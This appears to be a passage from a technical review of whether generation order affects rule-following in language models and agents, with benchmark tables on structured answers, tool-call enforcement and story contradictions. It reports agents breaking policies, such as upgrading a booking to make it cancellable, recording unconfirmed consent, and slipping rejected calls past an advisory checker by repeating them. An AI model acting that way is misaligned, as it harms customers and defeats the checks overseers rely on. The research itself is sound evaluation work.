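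In *Inference-Time Feedback for Reasoning Controllability in Diffusion Language Models*, Barbour and Zhan (2026) directly tested whether models could meet requirements on a whole document. They gave models 50 prompts about scientific work, such as designing a clinical trial or analysing gene activity. Each answer had to contain five headings in a fixed order (Goal, Controls, Readout, Analysis and Pitfalls), with two to four bullet points under each except Goal. It also had to avoid repetition, stay within 250 tokens and finish with an end marker on its own line.

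They compared autoregressive Qwen3 models with diffusion models of the same size. In two-stage hybrids, one model wrote a plan or draft and the other wrote the final answer. In the "rewritten" versions, a model criticised its own draft and then produced a new one. These are the percentages of answers that met each requirement:

| System | All headings | End marker | Bullet counts | No repetition |
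|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.6 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Autoregressive | 32 | 28 | 8 | 74 |
| Autoregressive, rewritten | 38 | 100 | 26 | 76 |
| Masked diffusion | 32 | 36 | 8 | 42 |
| Masked diffusion, rewritten | 44 | 100 | 6 | 30 |
| Block diffusion | 32 | 0 | 16 | 72 |
| Block diffusion, rewritten | 30 | 100 | 12 | 72 |
| Autoregressive plan, block diffusion answer | 64 | 2 | 32 | 48 |
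| Block diffusion draft, autoregressive answer | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| **8 billion parameters** | | | | |
| Autoregressive | 56 | 56 | 50 | 98 |
| Autoregressive, rewritten | 28 | 100 | 26 | 98 |
| Diffusion (WeDLM) | 66 | 26 | 58 | 98 |
| Diffusion (WeDLM), rewritten | 76 | 100 | 58 | 98 |
| Autoregressive plan, WeDLM answer | 28 | 56 | 10 | 100 |
| WeDLM draft, autoregressive answer | 48 | 24 | 20 | 98 |

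Answers that included all the headings almost always had them in the right order. The only exceptions came from one system, where 48% of answers had all the headings and 46% had them in the right order.

Barbour and Zhan conclude that diffusion models tend to preserve the overall structure better. For models working alone, the only evidence for this is the 8-billion-parameter pair, because all three small models produced the headings equally often. In that pair, WeDLM produced the headings in 66% of its answers and the autoregressive model in 56%, a difference of five answers out of 50. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in favour of the autoregressive model to 29 points in favour of WeDLM. The autoregressive model's lead on the end marker, 56% to 26%, is much less likely to be due to chance.

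The set-up also makes it hard to attribute the results to generation order. The autoregressive models sampled tokens with some randomness (temperature 0.7), while the diffusion models always took the most probable token. The two small diffusion models worked through blocks of 16 or 32 tokens, so they could not write all five headings before the details. WeDLM is an unusual diffusion model because it uses the one-directional attention of ordinary autoregressive models. No model could write more than 256 tokens, so a wordy answer could run out of room before the last heading, in which case the test measured brevity as much as structure.

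The end marker scores are perfect after rewriting only because a program added the marker whenever it was missing and deleted any text after it. Barbour and Zhan count the increase as an improvement in "local control", which also covers bullet counts and repetition. The added marker accounts for all of WeDLM's improvement. It also hides a decline in the large autoregressive model, whose share of answers with the right number of bullets fell from 50% to 26%.

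Without the marker, rewriting had no consistent effect. With rewriting, WeDLM produced five more answers with all the headings, while the large autoregressive model produced 14 fewer. The hybrids' results were just as inconsistent. An autoregressive plan raised the small block diffusion model's success with headings from 32% to 64% but lowered WeDLM's from 66% to 28%.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

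A fair test of order would use the same weights and attention for every order, as Ni and colleagues did. The model would generate one token per step, with the same temperature and maximum answer length for every order, and no program would repair the output before scoring. Researchers could then add parallel decoding as a separate condition and measure its effect on the score.

The task should require earlier text to depend on later text. For example, a report might have to open with its total cost and its number of recommendations, both of which follow from later sections. Researchers could compare three orders: left to right, the most certain blank first, and an order they set themselves that puts the later sections first. If only the order set by the researchers helped, that would mean order matters but models choose it poorly. The blocks would have to be large enough to hold the whole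 report, because otherwise the model would finalize the opening before it wrote the later sections.

The test would also need more prompts. Researchers would need about 370 independent answers from each system, not 50, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 56% and 66%. They should report the success rate for one attempt and for many attempts, and how varied the valid answers are.

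As with the puzzles, a comparison between a diffusion model and an autoregressive one should also give both the same total computation, including any used for notes or for repeated passes over the same blanks.

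## Rules that cover a whole document or a sequence of actions

Companies that use language models to answer customers usually write their rules in ordinary language, and most of these rules can't be expressed as a formal grammar. Tests from 2025 and 2026 show that models often break such rules. Where researchers have identified a cause, it is usually missing information, a skipped step or a forgotten fact. Generating the text in a different order would fix few of these failures.

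### A reply with four rules

Suppose a customer writes that a parcel never arrived, requests a refund and asks which address is on the account. The model must never promise a refund or contradict itself. It must verify the customer's identity before disclosing anything from the account, and include a notice about the right to complain somewhere in its reply.

| Rule | First sign of a violation | Another generation order | Notes | Revision before sending | Checker |
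|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise of a refund | When the meaning of the sentence is clear | No help | Help the model settle what it may offer | Can reword the sentence | Has to judge meaning |
| Identity before disclosure | At the first account detail | No help | Serve as a reminder | Can remove the detail | A program can withhold the data |
| Notice by the end | At the end | Little help, since there is room for it anywhere | Serve as a checklist | Can add the notice | A program can find fixed wording |
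| No contradiction | At the second of the two statements | Changes which statement has to match the other | Hold each fact in one place | Works if the model knows which statement is true | Easy for figures, hard for meaning |

A simple filter can't enforce the first rule. A filter for the word "refund" would block "I can't promise a refund" and allow "the money will be back with you by Friday". Even a good judge of meaning may have to wait for the end of the sentence, because "You will get your money back" might continue with "if the courier confirms the loss". Careful readers could disagree about whether that is still a promise.

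The identity rule is about the order of events, so the layout of a message can't satisfy it. A diffusion model could fill in the address first and then put a security question above it. The question would come before the address in the finished reply, but the customer would not have answered it yet, so the reply has to stop at the question.

To avoid contradicting itself, a left-to-right model mostly needs to use what it has already written. If a reply has said that an investigation takes five working days, the model only has to repeat that figure later. When it opens an invoice with the total, however, that figure depends on items it has not yet written.

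### Tone and toxicity

No single word has to make a reply rude, and a polite ending can soften a blunt opening. A classifier can score the tone of a complete text, but a left-to-right model needs to know how each possible next token affects the final score. The correct calculation resembles exact constrained decoding:

p(token | text so far, compliant text) ∝ p(token | text so far) × average score of the finished texts

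The average covers every way the model might continue after that token, weighted by probability. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, explain why a program can't compute this average directly. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹²⁵ continuations of 25 tokens. Unlike an automaton, a neural classifier can't summarise the text so far in a single state, so the program would have to score every complete continuation separately.

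Their method, SConE, estimates the average for each likely next token:

1. A smaller model that fills in blanks quickly drafts one continuation.
2. For each position in the draft, the method finds the probabilities of other tokens that would fit there, given the rest of the draft. It treats the positions as independent, which defines a large family of similar texts.
3. It computes the average embedding of that family.
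4. It runs the classifier once on the draft and measures how the score would change if the embedding changed slightly.
5. It uses this to estimate the family's average score. If the draft scores 0.70 and the change in embedding should lower the score by 0.05, the estimate is 0.65.

The method then multiplies each token's probability by its estimate and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.6 and an estimate of 0.5, while another has a probability of 0.4 and an estimate of 0.9. The products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the second token becomes more likely, at about 55%.

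Ahmed and colleagues tested this on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The model continued 400 prompts ten times each, with at most 25 tokens per continuation. Without steering, 149 prompts had at least one toxic continuation. Generating several complete drafts and keeping the one with the best score reduced this number to 11, and SConE reduced it to one.

Steering had a larger advantage when the model rarely produced the required attribute. When the researchers instead asked for toxic continuations of harmless prompts, SConE succeeded at least once for 88% of the prompts, compared with 37% for choosing among finished drafts.

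The same classifier steered the model and graded the results, so a text that the classifier wrongly accepted would have counted as a success. The outputs were also very short. In a long reply, whether a sentence promises a refund can depend on the word "not", which barely changes an average over hundreds of tokens, so the method would probably work less well for a rule about promising refunds than for one about tone.

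### Why an action differs from a sentence

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It writes a tool call as text, and a program runs the call. Before the program runs it, the model can write the parts of the call in any order and revise them. Afterwards, the model can only take further actions, and some actions can't be undone. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and then finds that the replacement is full, revising the text of the cancellation call won't restore the original booking.

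Actions also produce information that the model doesn't have in advance. A diffusion model can fill in the last line of a paragraph before the first, but it can't use the result of a database search before the search has run. It can choose the order in which it writes the parts of an action or a plan, but the actions still happen one after another.

Developers can leave more time for revision by separating a draft from its execution. In *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of customer-service agents, the agent prepares a draft, and a program submits it only after the simulated customer confirms its contents. The grading instructions of *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, require an agent to pause between looking something up and making an irreversible change if its policy demands confirmation. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that verifies a plan of actions in advance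 and then enforces the rules while the agent carries it out. A model could write such a plan in any order, but the plan has to allow for results that nobody knows yet.

### Enforcing the order of tool calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks tool calls before they run. A developer might require that an agent identify the customer before it looks up an order. The rule can add that the identification must have succeeded and that the order must belong to that customer. Agent-C then works as follows:

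1. It records each call, its result and the relevant facts from the company's database.
2. When the model proposes a call, a logic solver tests whether the record, with this call added, could still be continued in a way that satisfies every rule.
3. If not, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again. An open model can go back to the name of the tool, while a closed one has to generate the whole call again.
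4. If the attempts run out, the model receives an error message and continues from there.
5. When the model wants to finish, the solver tests whether the record may end. If an obligation is still open, such as closing a file, the run ends in an error state.

Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the rules, but not that every run will end normally. The solver also can't predict the results of later calls, so a rule can require the agent to call a tool later but can't require that call to succeed. The agent itself records the customer's consent by calling a special tool, so an agent that misunderstood the customer could record consent that the customer never gave.

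They tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. With Agent-C, every run obeyed the rules. The table shows how often the agents obeyed them without it, and how often they completed the task within the rules:

| Model and domain | Obeyed the rules, no enforcement | Completed within the rules, no enforcement | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
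| Qwen3-32B, shop | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

These models all write from left to right, which did not stop them from obeying rules about sequences of actions. But completing a task takes more than obeying the rules. On airline tasks, enforcement raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance by 30 points and its task success by only 1.5 points.

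Going back within a call also helped. With Qwen3-8B on the shop tasks, the version that could return to the tool name completed 42.1% of tasks within the rules, compared with 36.5% for the version that had to generate each rejected call again, and the first version wrote about 40% fewer tokens.

Checking only the most consequential tool calls can miss earlier mistakes. In *PolicyGuide*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) prove that an ideal checker keeps a procedure valid exactly when it runs at every point where the agent could first depart from the procedure. For example, a telephone company's agent helping with a fault has to diagnose the problem, give an instruction and verify the result. The agent may do all this without changing any data, so a checker that runs only before data changes would never run.

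PolicyGuide turns a policy into a flow chart. Before each reply, a second model finds the first unfinished step of every open request and tells the agent what to do next. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 four times on each task and counted the tasks it solved every time:

| Domain | Requirements that prescribe an order | No guidance | Check before data changes | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
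| Airline | 4.7% | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Shop | 3.6% | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telephone company | 54.0% | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The researchers also put the same flow chart into the agent's own instructions and removed the second model. On 40 of the telephone company's tasks, this version solved 32.5% every time, compared with 67.5% for the full system. On 40 shop tasks, the agent solved 35.0% with the flow chart in its instructions and 57.5% with no flow chart. Since the agent had the procedure in its instructions, it probably failed because it lost track of its place. PolicyGuide is only advisory, and an agent can get a rejected call through by immediately repeating it.

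### Right results from wrong procedures

Many benchmarks give an agent full credit if the database ends up in the right state, regardless of the steps the agent took. CXBench grades the result and the procedure separately. In one case, a customer telephones a bank to report an unauthorised payment, and the bank requires written confirmation. Under US rules, the bank must tell the customer about this requirement and give the address where the confirmation should be sent. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only one gave this notice.

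The benchmark has 120 tasks in six regulated fields, including banking, insurance and healthcare. Seven models achieved the right result in 69.3% of 840 runs, but did so while following the procedure in only 13.8%. The gap was widest in banking, where the figures were 94.3% and 5.7%.

Of the 466 runs that reached the right result through a faulty procedure, fixed rules about order and permissions caught 137. A language model that judged meaning caught 428, including 329 that had passed all the fixed rules. A perfect checker of tool-call order would therefore have missed most of the failures. The model agreed with an expert on 106 of 120 runs that the researchers had used to develop it. In ten of its 14 errors, it passed a run that should have failed.

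Other audits found similar gaps in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) examined 1,368 runs of the shop tasks. In 17 of them, the agent looked up product information before identifying the customer, and 13 of those 17 runs received full credit. *Soteria* describes an airline agent that also received full credit, even though it upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation and never checked whether the customer had already flown.

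Such violations are common in some models. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) checked runs of a later version, τ³-bench, against the full policies and found at least one violation in 123 of 164 runs by GLM-4.7-Flash and 151 of 163 by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Newer benchmarks also score whether the model followed the procedure. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) grades results, steps and policy compliance separately on 555 business tasks, and *Beyond IVR* (2026) represents customer-support procedures as graphs that show which step depends on which.

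None of these benchmarks compares generation orders, but two studies point to another cause of rule violations. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested cases in which the model couldn't see the facts on which a rule depended, and changing the generation order would not supply those facts. GPT-5.4 broke the rule in 58 of 60 risky cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), open models on τ²-bench airline tasks broke the policy when they had not checked it, but rarely did so after learning that an action was forbidden.

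### Diffusion models as agents

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from Zhen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DLLM Agent*. They placed an autoregressive and a diffusion model, each with 7 billion parameters, in the same web-research system. Both had the same tools and limits, and both received further training on the same records of agents at work. On 110 questions in Chinese, the results were:

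| Model | Correct answers | Tool calls per question | Questions with an unreadable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 15.5% | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| Diffusion | 15.5% | 6.7 | 6.4% |

The diffusion agent also finished more than 30% sooner. Zhen and colleagues conclude that it is better at coordinating several constraints, while the autoregressive agent is better at chains of dependent facts. But the evidence is weak, because each agent answered only about 17 questions correctly and those answers are split among four types of question. The diffusion model could refine only the action it was currently writing, and the two models had been trained differently before the experiment.

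Lu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows*, found much larger differences. Four diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters completed on average 2.0% to 7.5% of tasks in simulated households, science experiments and grid worlds. Two autoregressive models of similar size completed 31.8% and 45.0%. The diffusion models often repeated a failed action three or more times. None of them solved any tool-calling tasks that took several turns, while the autoregressive models solved 4.0% and 12.5%.

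Lu and colleagues attribute the failures to parallel decoding, which could explain malformed tool calls. But when a model repeats a failed action, the result of the first attempt is already in its context. Differences in training may explain this repetition better than either parallel decoding or generation order.

### Contradictions in long texts

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used OpenAI's o4-mini to look for contradictions. It found 0.11 contradictions per 10,000 words in GPT-5's stories, 0.31 in Gemini 2.5 Pro's, 0.52 in Claude Sonnet 4.5's and more than 3 in those of the weakest models. Errors in factual details and timelines were the most common.

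These rates are probably too low. When the researchers planted 1,000 contradictions in 200 other stories, the checker found 550 and professional writers found 171. About 88% of the checker's reports were correct. If natural contradictions are as easy to find as planted ones, the true rates are about 1.6 times those reported.

Contradictions about dates and times appeared an average of 30% of the story's length away from the fact they contradicted, or about 2,700 words in a 9,000-word story. Confusions about who is narrating were only about 5% of the story's length away. The long distances suggest that models lose track of facts.

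For left-to-right order to be the limit, the model would have to commit to an early statement that it could not later make true. In most of these stories, though, the later passage could have repeated the earlier fact. A diffusion model that writes in blocks also has to look back for that fact.

The number of contradictions grew roughly in proportion to length, but length alone doesn't explain the errors. In the *ConWriter* experiments, some models made fewer errors per 10,000 words in 12,000-word stories than in 3,000-word ones. Uncertainty may also contribute. In two Qwen3 models, the average entropy of the next-token distribution was 12% and 19% higher in contradictory passages than in the whole text.

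Most models also made more errors when they invented a story from a minimal premise than when they received an opening, an outline, or a beginning and an ending. The additional material left the models with fewer facts to invent, which could explain the difference even if settling the ending first doesn't help. None of these studies changed the generation order while keeping the network, context and instructions the same, so they can't measure the effect of order.

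### Checking during generation or afterwards

An irreversible action has to be checked before it is executed. A reply can be checked after the whole draft is ready, as long as the customer doesn't see the words as the model writes them. A check of the finished draft can find a missing notice and compare statements from different paragraphs. It also raises fewer false alarms than checking each sentence separately. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable sentences, sentence-by-sentence checks interrupt about a third of acceptable 20-sentence replies.

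Checking only at the end works less well for long texts. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) reports that when a judge reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it finds grows far more slowly than the story's length, because it can't list them all. In the paper's system, the model writes one chapter at a time from a fixed outline and a record of the story's current state, which it updates after each chapter. It can also search earlier chapters and correct errors before it continues.

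Li and colleagues suggest in *Lost in Stories* that a system could check a passage whenever the model's uncertainty rises. This would save computation but miss contradictions that the model writes with confidence. With software, there is less need to guess where to check. If one file still uses the old name of a function that was renamed in another file, a compiler or a test can often find the mismatch in the finished program, whatever order the model wrote the files in.
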